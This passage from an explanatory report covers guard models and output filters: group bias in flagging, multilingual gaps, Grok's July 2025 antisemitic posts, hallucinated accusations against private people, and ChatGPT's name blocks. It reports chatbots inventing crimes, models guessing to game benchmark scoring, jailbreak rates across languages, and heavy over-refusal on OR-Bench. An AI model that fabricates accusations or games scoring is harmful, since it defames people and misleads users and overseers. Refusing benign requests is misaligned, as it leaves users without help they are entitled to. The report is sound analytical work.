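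The counts of 508 and 87 are uncertain, and their exact ratio may well be wrong. The problem disappeared when Becker and colleagues used the original study's thresholds, so they attribute it to their own thresholds, which they had tuned for the best overall F1. The counts are also hard to reconcile with the rest of their paper, which lists only 314 samples about gay people in the new dataset, about half as many as Perspective supposedly flagged.

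The direction is more believable, because the original study found the same group at the bottom with different thresholds. Perspective's F1 in that study was 0.667 for text about gay people and 0.933 for text about Christians. The disappearing errors also show that the threshold with the best score across 34 groups can work very badly for one of them, and an operator who looks only at the overall score won't notice.

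Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, looked for similar patterns in ordinary web pages. They audited seven systems. Four were filters that developers use to remove unwanted text from training data: two word lists and two classifiers. The other three were guard models. The researchers ran them on English sentences from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and compared how often each system flagged sentences that mentioned different kinds of people. Four of the seven flagged mentions of transgender people between 1.5 and 1.8 times as often as mentions of cisgender people, meaning people who are not transgender. The same four also flagged women more often than men:

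| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list of sexual terms | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

The rates are so high because the researchers calculated them only on sentences that at least one of the four training-data filters had flagged. They would be much lower in everyday text. By contrast, a word list of slurs flagged cisgender mentions slightly more often than transgender ones (5.7% versus 3.5%), because it contained no words specific to transgender people.

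A filter can flag mentions of one group more often than another without being wrong. Much of the web's text about transgender people and women may be pornography or advertising for it, which a filter for sexual content should flag. The audit gives this explanation some support. The flags from MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard matched the list of sexual terms fairly closely, and the filters for slurs and abuse much less. Llama Guard 3 flagged 95.9% of mentions of Central Americans, against 26.2% for other regions, but nearly all the sentences mentioning Central Americans also contained a word from the sexual list. The guard models may therefore have been reacting to the sexual words rather than the region.

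Two linguistics students read 500 sentences and decided which they would remove, to check whether the flags were justified. They would have kept 91.3% of what the guard models flagged and 88.5% of what the training-data filters flagged. One flagged sentence they would have kept, apparently from a review, praised a drag queen as one of the most compelling characters in a story.

These percentages are not false positive rates for hateful text, partly because the researchers chose the 500 sentences to include many on which the systems disagreed. The two students also disagreed with each other on about 15% of decisions. They were weighing the harm of keeping a text against the harm of losing it, while a guard model applies its developer's policy, so Llama Guard 3 may have been right under Meta's rules to flag a sentence that a student thought worth keeping. Still, the audit and HateBench used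 very different texts, and both found more flags on texts that contained words for particular groups.

The effects of this can build up. If a training-data filter removes harmless text about transgender people, the language model learns less about them. If a guard model then blocks some of the language model's harmless answers about them, users see even less. Stranisci and colleagues recommend that developers publish how often their filters flag text about each group, which would let an operator spot the problem before users do.

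### Other languages

Most of this evidence is in English. Llama Guard 4 misses more violations in other languages, and independent tests also find that English results are a poor guide to how well filters work in those languages. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a test built around African languages, reports that every family of guard model did best in English. The smaller version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard had an F1 of 0.97 on the English texts. The paper calls such scores a "deceptive ceiling" because models score lower in languages with less training data.

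The most detailed figures are for Arabic. Abdelnasser and colleagues had two experts label 1,440 answers from Arabic language models as safe or unsafe, with a third to settle disagreements, and compared the labels with those of three guard models:

| Guard model | Share of answers labelled correctly |
|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 84.7% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 65.3% |
| PolyGuard | 59.0% |
| Majority vote of the three | 67.8% |

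PolyGuard scored 59%, but a system that called every answer safe would have scored about 58%. PolyGuard called nearly every answer safe and caught only 6.7% of the unsafe ones. Its developers had trained it for 17 languages, largely on machine-translated examples. The majority vote did worse than Qwen3Guard alone because the two weaker models could outvote the strong one. Anyone who labels training data by a vote of existing filters, as Li and colleagues did for their Streaming Content Monitor, runs the same risk.

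Hate is only one of twelve content categories in the Arabic test. Almost all of the answers were in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, so the test doesn't show how the guard models would handle insults in Egyptian or Moroccan dialect.

Better training data can close much of the gap between languages. *IndicGuard* (2026) describes a guard model trained for Indian languages. The model's average F1 on answers was 0.884 across ten languages other than English, 0.01 below its English score. Its average was lower for harms that depend on local culture (0.825) than for generic harms (0.869). A hateful remark about caste or a local festival may contain no word that a filter was trained to flag.

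Some of the best-known findings about language concern whether chatbots refuse harmful requests, so they don't necessarily apply to filters. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports that two models behaved slightly less safely outside English, though within about 10–15% of their English results. The gap appeared in Mandarin Chinese and Japanese as well as in languages with little training data, such as Swahili.

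Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tested 61 configurations, each a language model with particular settings, in ten languages and collected 1.9 million responses. Jailbreaks worked most often in English for 22 of the 61, including all 16 configurations of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of the English prompts and 12.3% of the Bengali ones. The researchers found that failure to understand the other languages explained only about 2% of Grok's responses.

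An operator can't tell from a system's success in English whether it will work in other languages, so its refusals and its filter both need testing in each language that users write in.

### A comparison that scored only requests

In 2026, Artificial Analysis compared guard models and moderation services on the same 7,232 prompts. It worked in partnership with NVIDIA, which makes several of the models compared, but describes its analysis as independent. The prompts came from three public collections. ToxicChat supplied 5,083 real requests, and WildGuardTest supplied 1,699 prompts, some written by people and some by machine. The other 450 came from XSTest, which tests for overblocking. It includes 250 safe requests that contain words often found in unsafe ones, so a filter that reacts to single words will wrongly flag many of them.

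The comparison reports separately how much unsafe content each model catches and how much safe content it lets through, because two models with the same F1 score can make opposite kinds of mistakes. It also measures each model's speed.

But Artificial Analysis scored only the requests. Some of the guard models can also take the chatbot's answer as input, and Artificial Analysis left that field empty. The results therefore don't show which model is best at checking answers. WildGuardTest includes answers that people have labelled as harmful or harmless, so a later version of the benchmark could test this without new data.

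The headline score is also an average that weights each collection equally, so XSTest's 450 specially written prompts count as much as ToxicChat's 5,083 real ones. This is a reasonable way to stop the largest collection from dominating, but the ToxicChat result is more relevant to a company whose users resemble ToxicChat's. The collections also mix hateful text with other harms, such as violence and fraud, so the average doesn't show which model is best at catching hateful text.

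### Grok's posts of July 2025

Tests measure how well filters work when they are switched on. In July 2025, Grok published a series of antisemitic posts on X, the social network Musk also owns, apparently without any effective check before publication.

Grok replies publicly on X when a user tags it. The web page *groks instructies* reproduces xAI's account of how Grok came to post offensive replies. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI changed code that prepared posts for Grok and accidentally added a set of old instructions to the ones Grok was already following. Staff noticed the replies the next morning, and xAI switched Grok's replies off at 3:13 that afternoon, about 16 hours after the change.

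The company then added and removed instructions to find which were responsible, and blamed three. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering. The third told it to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. When Grok answered a hateful post, these instructions pushed it towards a hateful reply. According to xAI, Grok prioritised matching the earlier posts over answering responsibly or refusing.

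The accidental update may not have been the only cause. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, notes that xAI had changed Grok's public instructions a few days earlier, over the 4 July weekend, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes Musk's explanation from 9 July that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

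Whatever the mix of causes, Grok lacked a working output filter to check its finished replies before they were published. xAI describes three other safeguards: tests before release, monitoring by staff, and feedback from users. The tests did not prevent the failure, and xAI says the faulty code was separate from the language model. Staff and users could react only to posts that were already public. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) reports that, while the posts were still spreading, Grok's account announced that xAI had "taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". If xAI had to introduce this step on 8 July, it either had no such filter before or had one that was not working.

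An output filter checks only the reply, so it could have worked without anyone finding the faulty instructions. It would probably have missed some posts, but the three HateBench filters in the table above caught between 81% and 90% of blunt hateful text, and catching even some of the posts would have warned staff during the night. The delay would hardly have mattered, because a reply on X appears all at once and nobody would notice if it came a second later.

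xAI later said that it had deleted the old instructions, tested Grok again on simulations of the threads that had gone wrong, and added new monitoring and checks before release. Its list of fixes does not describe the ban on hate speech that it had announced on 8 July, so readers can't tell whether that was a filter or just another instruction to the model.

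## How can a filter tell a false allegation from a true one?

A filter could probably have caught most of Grok's antisemitic posts from their wording. But the sentence "Dora Venning took $40,000 from the charity" is ordinary reporting if she took the money and defamation if she didn't. A filter that reads only the text gives the same output in both cases, so it must be wrong in one of them, even with more training examples or a larger model.

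Guard models do have some knowledge from their training data. A model trained on thousands of articles about a famous fraud trial can recognise a true sentence about the defendant. It probably has little or no information about a charity's bookkeeper, though, and it lacks facts newer than its training data, which is why Meta warns that Llama Guard 4 may need up-to-date facts to judge defamation. A designer can have the filter judge a narrower question than whether an allegation is true, or give it evidence from outside the text.

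### A legal test that stops at factual claims

Zufall, Horsmann and Zesch (2019), in *From legal to technical concept*, wanted to know which political Twitter posts were crimes under German law. They wrote a series of yes-or-no questions that a person can answer from the post alone, partly so that researchers could label training data cheaply. German criminal law has three relevant offences. The first, insult, covers expressions of contempt, usually opinions that nobody can prove true or false. The second is making a damaging factual claim about someone to others that nobody can prove true. The third, which carries the heaviest penalty, is spreading such a claim while knowing it is false.

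Gnadt, Meidinger and Aßenmacher (2026), in *MUCnoHARM@GermEval Shared Task 2026*, set out the six steps of the scheme:

1. Does the post target a living person or a specific group that readers can tell apart from the general public? If not, it is not punishable.
2. Does it express contempt, or allege failings that could lower the target's standing? If not, it is not punishable.
3. Is it a value judgment or a factual claim? A value judgment goes on to step 4. A factual claim ends the assessment.
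4. Is it an abusive insult, which breaks a taboo and serves only to degrade? If so, it is punishable.
5. Does it contribute to a debate of public interest? If so, it is usually not punishable.
6. Is it abusive criticism, which goes beyond plausible criticism mainly to offend? If so, it is usually punishable.

When the last steps conflict, a judge has to weigh the circumstances, and Zufall and colleagues left that part out of the scheme.

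The scheme can apply every step to "Venning is a filthy rat". The sentence targets a living person, expresses contempt and states an opinion, so the remaining questions are whether it is an abusive insult, whether it serves any public debate, and whether it is abusive criticism. "Venning took $40,000 from the charity" passes the first two steps but stops at the third because it alleges a fact. A court would have to hear evidence about the money, and the post contains none. The scheme can therefore settle most name-calling but not the accusation, which could do Venning far more harm.

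Zufall and colleagues found that most of the offensive posts they examined were not crimes and still contributed to public debate. They also found that people without legal training could apply the scheme reliably enough compared with an expert, though they were more lenient about what counts as disparaging.

The second German offence also makes the decision harder for a filter with access to evidence. Under German law, an accusation can be criminal because nobody can show that it is true, whereas a claimant in Arizona needs a statement that is provably false. If a filter searches for evidence about Venning and finds nothing either way, that result counts against the accuser in Germany and against Venning in Arizona.

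### What the GermEval experiment measured

GermEval is a contest for software that processes German. One of its 2026 tasks was to find tweets that fell under the three offences. The organisers had labelled the tweets with the six-step scheme. Gnadt and colleagues worked with 3,263 labelled tweets, about 13% of them criminally relevant. People wrote the tweets, so the results are only indirect evidence about chatbot text.

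The researchers tested four open-weight language models with many prompts, varying how much law each prompt contained, from the bare titles of the offences to all six steps, and which labelled tweets it included as examples. Google's Gemma-4 26B had the best result in the main experiment, a macro F1 of 0.733, when given all six steps and eight examples chosen for their similarity to the tweet under review. It reached 0.754 with a fixed set of eight examples, but the researchers had picked that set by trying thirty candidates on 300 tweets from the same collection, so the higher figure may slightly overstate the model's performance.

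Macro F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for the criminal tweets and one for all the others. The others are much easier to get right, and they lift the average. The 0.733 combines an F1 of about 0.56 on criminal tweets with about 0.91 on the rest. The errors are easier to see as counts. For every 1,000 tweets, of which 130 are criminal, the published precision and recall imply roughly these results:

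| System | Criminal tweets caught | Criminal tweets missed | Other tweets wrongly flagged | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 26B, prompted | 96 | 34 | 120 | 0.733 |
| Gemma-4 E4B, retrained on the labels | 56 | 74 | 24 | 0.741 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, prompted | 55 | 75 | 108 | 0.636 |
| EuroLLM 22B, prompted | 96 | 34 | 438 | 0.474 |
| Copying the label of the most similar tweet | 47 | 83 | 73 | 0.644 |

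The first two systems have nearly the same macro F1 but make opposite mistakes. The prompted model catches about three-quarters of the criminal tweets, but more than half of its flags are wrong. About 70% of the much smaller retrained model's flags are correct, but it misses more than half of the criminal tweets. At their best settings, the four prompted models missed 26% to 57% of the criminal tweets. Gnadt and colleagues conclude that such models can help pick out posts for people to review but should not moderate on their own.

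The crude method in the last row of the table has no legal knowledge, but it still beat two of the four models on macro F1. The researchers suspect that the tweets are so similar that shared words reveal the label. More legal detail in the prompt generally helped. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.440 when given only the titles of the offences and no examples, and 0.716 when it answered the six steps as separate questions with examples.

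Even a perfect score would be little evidence that a model can spot false allegations. Gnadt and colleagues' prompts class a tweet that is mainly a factual claim as not criminally relevant, so a model that followed them perfectly would clear "Venning took $40,000 from the charity" whether or not she took it. The task is mostly about insult, as the example tweets show. Of the eight with the criminal label in the two fixed sets, seven are plain abuse, such as calling somebody an idiot. Only the eighth comes close to a checkable accusation, calling someone a charlatan for not producing a verifiable dissertation.

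*Nürnberg NLP @ GermEval Shared Task 2026* (2026), from another team in the contest, uses a prompt that defines the criminal class to include dishonouring factual claims that are "not provably true" and claims that the writer knows to be false. That is closer to the statute, but a model given just the tweet can only guess from its tone which claims are provable and what the writer knew.

In Germany, prosecutors usually pursue defamation only when the victim asks them to, and the victim is often best placed to say that an accusation is false. Gnadt and colleagues therefore think automatic detection is less useful in practice for defamation than for incitement to hatred, which prosecutors can pursue without a request from the victim.

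### Rules about wording

A company can also write rules that a filter can apply without knowing what happened at the charity. For example, a rule might forbid a chatbot to present an accusation as established fact before any court has ruled. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI systems apply many kinds of written rules. Its benchmark has 1,000 invented conversations between a user and a chatbot across ten subjects, including defamation.

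The thirty defamation scenarios resemble requests that an ordinary person might make. In one, the user wants an email warning neighbours that a handyman "steals from elderly clients". Others involve a school newsletter item about a bus driver under investigation and a letter telling donors that a vendor defrauded their charity. All names are fictional, so there are no outside facts to look up. The system under test receives the conversation and a policy, and must list exactly which rules the chatbot broke.

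Each conversation comes with three policies of increasing difficulty. The first has about 16 separate rules. The second has about 29, including exceptions and conditions that change how other rules apply. The third has about 33 and uses an invented legal vocabulary, so that a system can't rely on what it learned in training. These are the shares of conversations, across all ten subjects, in which three systems listed the broken rules exactly:

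| System | Separate rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |

An exact match is a hard standard when each conversation breaks five to seven rules, and a filter that missed one rule of six might still block an answer that should be blocked. The drop for gpt-oss-safeguard still matters, because an operator would choose this kind of model to read a policy. When the researchers gave it one rule at a time, with any related rules attached, its exact matches on the second type of policy rose from 2.0% to 42.3%. An operator with a complicated defamation policy would do better to split it up, though each answer would then need many more checks.

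In just over half of the sampled errors on basic rules, GPT-5.5 matched familiar words without checking who held a view or whether the text rejected it. For example, in a conversation about academic authorship, the chatbot said that some people might want to credit an AI as co-author, then explained that most guidelines rule this out. GPT-5.5 treated the chatbot as having endorsed the idea. This kind of error matters particularly for defamation, because a filter that made it could block "The newspaper has withdrawn its claim that Venning took the money" just for containing the words "Venning took the money".

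Wording rules can also let damaging false accusations through even when the generator follows them. "According to a former colleague, Venning took $40,000" obeys a rule against stating accusations as fact. If the accusation is false, the sentence may still hurt Venning nearly as much as a flat statement that she took the money.

### Why models invent facts about little-known people

The need for evidence is greatest when the accusation comes from the model itself, because models can make up facts about people. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. They also asked three popular chatbots, without web search, for the title of Kalai's dissertation and got three different wrong titles.

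Part of the explanation lies in the first stage of training, when a model learns from a huge body of text. Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns that recur in millions of documents. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that has not memorised a person's birthday cannot work it out from the rest of the training data.

Kalai and colleagues make this precise by comparing writing with an easier task, sorting statements into true and false. Imagine a test in which half of the statements are true and half are random falsehoods. A model that sorts badly must also write falsehoods:

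share of falsehoods written ≥ 2 × share of statements sorted wrongly − (number of possible true statements ÷ number of possible false ones) − δ

The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the training data, and is normally small after this stage. Each birthday has 364 wrong dates and one right one, so the term in brackets is close to zero. If a model tells true birthdays from false ones no better than a coin toss, it gets half of them wrong, and the formula implies that nearly every birthday it writes will be false. The formula also matters for filters, because a guard model with the same gaps in its training data as the chatbot will be bad at judging the statements that the chatbot is likely to invent.

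The same reasoning gives a rule of thumb for rare facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model that has just finished this stage should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Facts about private people tend to appear only once or not at all. The charity's annual report may be the only page on the web that mentions Dora Venning.

It should be easier for a model to avoid inventing an accusation than a birthday, because most people have never faced a criminal charge. A model that replied "none that I know of" about every unfamiliar bookkeeper would nearly always be right. But the employer's question about a scandal encourages the model to make one up.

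Later training could teach models to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading them discourages it. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 5% chance of guessing correctly expects 0.05 points from a guess and 0 from "I don't know", so it always does better on average by guessing. If a wrong answer lost three points, guessing would raise the expected score only when the model was more than 75% likely to be right. Kalai and colleagues want the scoring of the main benchmarks changed, because adding a few special tests for made-up facts would leave the incentive to guess in place.

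Tests with news questions suggest that chatbots now decline to answer less often. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tests leading chatbots on false claims that are spreading online. According to the technology site The Decoder, the chatbots declined to answer 31% of NewsGuard's questions in August 2024 and none a year later. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that the share of answers repeating a false claim rose from 18% to 35% over the same period. Its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports a share of more than 28% for eleven chatbots in January 2026. That round used only ten false claims, so the apparent improvement may not mean much.

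These tests don't separate guessing from repeating a bad source, such as a rumour on a website. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) links the rise to developers' decisions to make their chatbots answer more questions and to give them access to the web. Both changes made the chatbots more useful for some requests.

### Checking an accusation against evidence

An output filter that checks accusations against evidence must first find them. The opening steps of the German scheme work well for this. The filter looks for a living person, a damaging statement and a factual claim. The scheme would stop there, but the filter goes on to look for evidence. It turns the sentence into a claim it can check, such as that police charged Dora Venning, a bookkeeper, with embezzlement in 2019. Any accusation the filter fails to find reaches the user unchecked.

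Without consulting an outside source, the filter can put the same question to the model several times and compare the answers. Kalai and colleagues note that inconsistent answers can reveal an invented fact, as the three birthdays did. If one answer has Venning embezzling in 2019 and another has her forging cheques in 2015, the model is probably making it up. But the model will repeat a falsehood consistently if it appeared often in the training data, and the method doesn't help when the user supplied the accusation.

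The next check is whether a quoted source exists. *VEX-Bench* (2026) gives an idea of how much this could catch. It examined fabricated news articles by seven language models and counted how many of the details in them were real:

| Detail in the fabricated articles | Share that was real, by model |
|---|---|
| Institutions | 52% to 90% |
| People | 5% to 36% |
| Publications | 24% at most |
| Contact details | 2% to 6% |

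A filter that looked up every cited publication would have failed to find at least three-quarters of them. The named police force or court often did exist, so checking only for its existence would not have shown whether the claim was true. The models in this test were asked to fabricate articles, so the shares may differ for a chatbot that invents a source while trying to answer an honest question.

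Looking up sources also produces false alarms. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), a study of non-existent citations in scientific papers, notes that an automatic check can mistake real references to non-English journals and to news media for fakes, and that a person often has to verify them. The same could happen with a small local newspaper, which may well be the only outlet that covered a case at a charity.

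A source that exists may still not support the claim. Henderson and colleagues cite a test of AI search engines in which the citations fully supported only about half of the sentences. With accusations, the mistake is often about who did what. *AI chatbot falsely accuses journalist of crimes* (Ibrahim, 2026) describes a retired journalist whom Microsoft's Copilot falsely linked to crimes that he had only reported on. His name appeared alongside those crimes in his own articles, so a filter that looked for the name and the offence on the same page would have wrongly confirmed the accusation. The filter needed to identify him as the author and somebody else as the defendant.

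The filter must also check that the source is about the right person. Edwards and Binns (2024), in *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era*, mention a technology expert who sued for libel in the United States after a chatbot attributed to him the acts of a convicted man with the same name. The attribution was false, though the conviction was real and well documented.

### Three answers about Dora Venning

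Suppose Venning, the bookkeeper, has done nothing wrong. In 2019 a court in another state convicted a different Dora Venning, a travel agent, of embezzlement. A gossip site later confused the two women and wrote that the charity's bookkeeper was the one convicted. Four other sites copied the story.

The employer asks three chatbots about the scandal. The first drafts an answer that police charged the bookkeeper with embezzlement, "according to the *Larkfield Courier*", which never published such an article. The second drafts "In 2019 a court convicted Dora Venning of embezzlement" and cites the court record. The third drafts the same sentence with the words "the charity's bookkeeper" added, and cites the gossip site. The same filter checks all three:

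| Check | Invented article | Court record | Gossip site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the answer accuse a named person of something factual? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does the source exist? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Does the source support the sentence? | | Yes | Yes |
| Is it about the bookkeeper? | | No | Yes |
| Is the source correct? | | Yes | No |

The first answer is the easiest to stop. The *Courier* is a real newspaper in this example, so the filter must check whether the article exists. If it finds no article, it can remove the accusation, because an invented charge has no other support.

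The second answer is true of someone else and has an excellent source. It defames the bookkeeper only because the employer will assume it is about her. The filter can catch the mistake if it compares ages, occupations and places, but the employer typed only a name. A cautious filter would let the chatbot say that the record concerns a travel agent in another state, who may not be the person the employer means. It should never let the chatbot merge details from two people into one biography.

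The third answer passes every check except the last, which is the hardest. The article exists, names the right woman and makes exactly the same claim as the chatbot. A filter that counts sources would find five that agree, but four are copies of the first. It would do better to trace the claim back to the court record, which shows that a travel agent was convicted, not Venning. This works because a conviction is a public event. If the gossip site had claimed instead that Venning took money and the charity covered it up, there would be no record to check, and the filter would have to judge the site's reliability.

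Suppose the bookkeeper really was convicted, but only a small local paper reported it. A filter that requires two independent sources would suppress a true answer that the employer has good reason to want. Stricter evidence rules protect innocent people but also hide real wrongdoing, much as a lower threshold catches more hateful text but also blocks more harmless text.

A missing source is also weaker evidence of a false accusation when the accusation comes from the user. The charity's chair might have bank statements showing that Venning took the money and ask a chatbot to help draft a report to the police. No newspaper has covered it, so the filter finds no source, just as it would for the former colleague's invented story. If it blocks both, it fails someone with a legitimate complaint. It could allow a report addressed to the police and refuse a public post, but it would then be sorting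 requests by the likely use of the text, without determining whether the accusation is true.

### Declining to answer

When the evidence is missing or contradictory, the chatbot can decline to answer. It might tell the employer that it found no reliable report of wrongdoing by this person, which is accurate and harms nobody. It could also refuse every question about crimes by people who are not public figures, or the company could block a person's name. These cruder methods would also suppress true answers.

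*Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes two tests that the Swiss developers of Apertus 1.5, a family of open-weight models, ran before releasing the models. They prompted the models to confirm a lawsuit that never took place. They also asked for biographies of private people, to see whether the models would give enough correct detail to identify someone and then get the rest wrong. They ran the tests in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian.

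The models refused most biography requests. When they answered, they added a disclaimer or wrote something too vague to connect with a real person. They almost always rejected the imaginary lawsuit, except in Serbian, which the researchers included as a language with little training data. Results varied widely between languages and between names. Xu and colleagues judged these results better than those of other common open-weight models and went ahead with the release.

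They don't give the number of names or prompts, or the share of answers that contained a false accusation, so nobody can compare the result with another model's. The refusals may also partly reflect general caution. OR-Bench tests whether a model refuses requests that only sound harmful. On its hard section, the finished 8-billion-parameter Apertus model refused 81.5% of the prompts, and the 70-billion-parameter one refused 67.6%. Both had refused fewer than 4% at an earlier stage of training. Xu and colleagues note that some of those prompts should be refused. Still, a model that refuses this often will also refuse many questions about private people, including some it could have answered correctly.

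### How often models invent accusations

No one appears to have properly measured how often a chatbot invents a false accusation when asked about a real person. The NewsGuard percentages cover false news claims in general, the GermEval scores cover mostly insults written by people, and the Apertus test has no published numbers.

The closest evidence on this question is an informal test by the magazine City & State, described in The Decoder's *Meta AI chatbot fabricates sexual harassment allegations against US politicians*. The magazine gave Meta's chatbot the names of more than a dozen lawmakers, each with a phrase that suggested misconduct. In most cases the chatbot produced a detailed story about allegations and investigations that never happened.

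The test covered only a dozen or so politicians, too few to estimate how often a model makes false accusations, and every prompt pointed towards a scandal. An employer who asked a neutral question about an applicant's career might see far fewer. The politicians were also public figures, and a model has more information to draw on about them than about a bookkeeper. The known cases don't give a rate either. The technology expert and the retired journalist found out what a chatbot had written about them, but someone who loses a job over an answer that only the employer read may never learn why.

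## What happens when a company blocks a name or a reported falsehood?

In early 2023, ChatGPT's output falsely named Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, among those found guilty in a bribery case involving his former employer, Note Printing Australia. Hood learned of this from members of the public. His lawyers told reporters that he had alerted the authorities to the bribes and had never been charged, according to Fortune (2023).

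Hood threatened to sue and gave OpenAI 28 days to act. *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (Ars Technica, 2024) reports that the dispute ended in April 2023, when OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements. But by the middle of that year, ChatGPT was breaking off whenever Hood's name came up, whatever the topic. OpenAI had apparently introduced a name block, a fixed rule that stops a chatbot's answer whenever a listed name appears.

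### Six names that stopped ChatGPT

Other blocks came to light in late November 2024, after Reddit users asked why ChatGPT would not write "David Mayer". People testing other names soon had a list of six. Ars Technica and Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* both looked for a reason behind each one:

| Name | Who it belongs to | Known complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Brian Hood | Australian mayor | Threatened to sue over a false claim |
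| Jonathan Turley | American law professor | Wrote about a false claim but did not sue |
| Guido Scorza | Italian data protection expert | Wrote about having his data deleted |
| Jonathan Zittrain | American law professor | None |
| David Faber | American television journalist | None |
| David Mayer | Many people | None |

Ars Technica concluded that OpenAI had blocked the names because of complaints about false answers. Techdirt called this speculation. Benj Edwards, who wrote the Ars Technica article, replied in Techdirt's comments that OpenAI knew of his reporting and had not disputed it. The explanation is convincing for Hood because of the timing, but it fits some of the other names badly. Zittrain had neither threatened to sue nor asked for a block. Mark Walters did sue OpenAI for defamation in 2023, but his name caused no error. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 855*, an entry in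 a public collection of AI failures, links the six names to defamation lawsuits, which overstates what anyone has shown.

OpenAI explained only the block on David Mayer. It first said that ChatGPT may withhold information about people to protect their privacy. It then said that "one of our tools mistakenly flagged this name", according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. The name was working again by 3 December. Cuthbertson (2024) reported the next day, in *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things*, that the other names were still blocked.

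The blocks affected only ChatGPT. Ars Technica found that the names caused no errors in the interface that developers use to build products on OpenAI's models, so those products could still write the names and perhaps the false claims too. Turley (2024) writes in *Ghosted by ChatGPT* that *The Washington Post* had already found Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, repeating the false claim about him.

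At least one block was still in place in April 2025, when MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative campaign group, repeatedly asked ChatGPT who Turley was and each time got the reply "I'm unable to produce a response." The group suspects political censorship, but Turley does not believe that OpenAI was retaliating against him. No published test from 2026 appears to show whether any of the names is still blocked. They may be, even though OpenAI has since released newer models, because a filter outside the model can stay in place when the model changes.

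### What a name block costs

A name block uses a word list made up of people's names. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* found that typing a listed name anywhere in a request ended the chat, even in the middle of a conversation about something else. The error also appeared when a user typed the name backwards and asked ChatGPT to reverse it, so that the name would appear only in the answer. Some users saw the chatbot start to reply, then erase what it had written and show an error. These behaviors fit Ars Technica's description of an output filter that compares the chatbot's text with a fixed list.

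Suppose OpenAI blocked "Dora Venning" after ChatGPT told the employer that a court had convicted her of embezzlement. The block would catch that falsehood every time it appeared with her full name. It would also stop the chatbot from saying that she keeps a charity's accounts, or that the person convicted was a travel agent with the same name. The travel agent and every other Dora Venning could not use ChatGPT for a job application that included her name. Ars Technica gives the example of a teacher who wants help sorting a class list that includes a David Mayer.

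Blocking a person's name also blocks accurate information about them. While Hood's name was blocked, ChatGPT couldn't repeat the false claim about him, but it also couldn't tell anyone that he had reported the bribes. Turley says OpenAI never contacted him, before or after it blocked his name. He asks whether people should have a "right to be known" as well as a right to be forgotten, and notes that American law has no established precedent for one.

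Blocking a name can also start rumours. When ChatGPT refused to write "David Mayer", 404 Media counted five threads about it on a Reddit forum for conspiracy theories. Many posters there decided that the name belonged to an heir to the Rothschild banking fortune, though no evidence supported this. An employer who asked about Venning and got an error message might likewise wonder what she had to hide.

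A name block also gives outsiders a way to disrupt the chatbot. Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer at Scale AI, showed that ChatGPT would stop if it processed an image containing a blocked name in barely legible type, and the user might not know why. Ars Technica suggests that a website owner could use a blocked name to stop ChatGPT from reading the site's pages. This could also happen by accident, since any news article about the blocks contains the names.

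A block works only where the company applies it. In August 2024 Robby Starbuck, an American activist and filmmaker, learned that Meta's chatbot was falsely linking him to the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. According to his complaint in *Starbuck v Meta* (2025), he notified Meta the same day, in a public post to its executives and a letter from his lawyer. Three days later an outside lawyer for Meta replied that the company was investigating. The next day, an email from Facebook's support address said "we do not understand how we may be responsible for this content" and suggested that he contact whoever had posted it.

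Starbuck alleges that the false answers continued for months before Meta removed his name from the chatbot's written replies. He says that in April 2025 a new voice feature was making further false claims about him, including that he had pleaded guilty to an offence. Part of his account has independent support. A Wall Street Journal report in the AI Incident Database confirms that the chatbot refused to answer direct questions about him. Fox Business' *Robby Starbuck sues Meta, claiming AI chatbot defamed him* quotes an apology from Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, who conceded that the company's fix "didn't address the underlying problem".

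### Blocking the claim instead of the name

Eugene Volokh, an American law professor, has proposed something narrower. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, he argues that a company should block a particular false claim once it has received a notice about it. His example is a man he calls R.R., about whom a chatbot had invented a federal prosecution, complete with quotations from real publications. The design has four steps:

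1. R.R. tells the company that the quotations don't exist and that nobody has prosecuted him.
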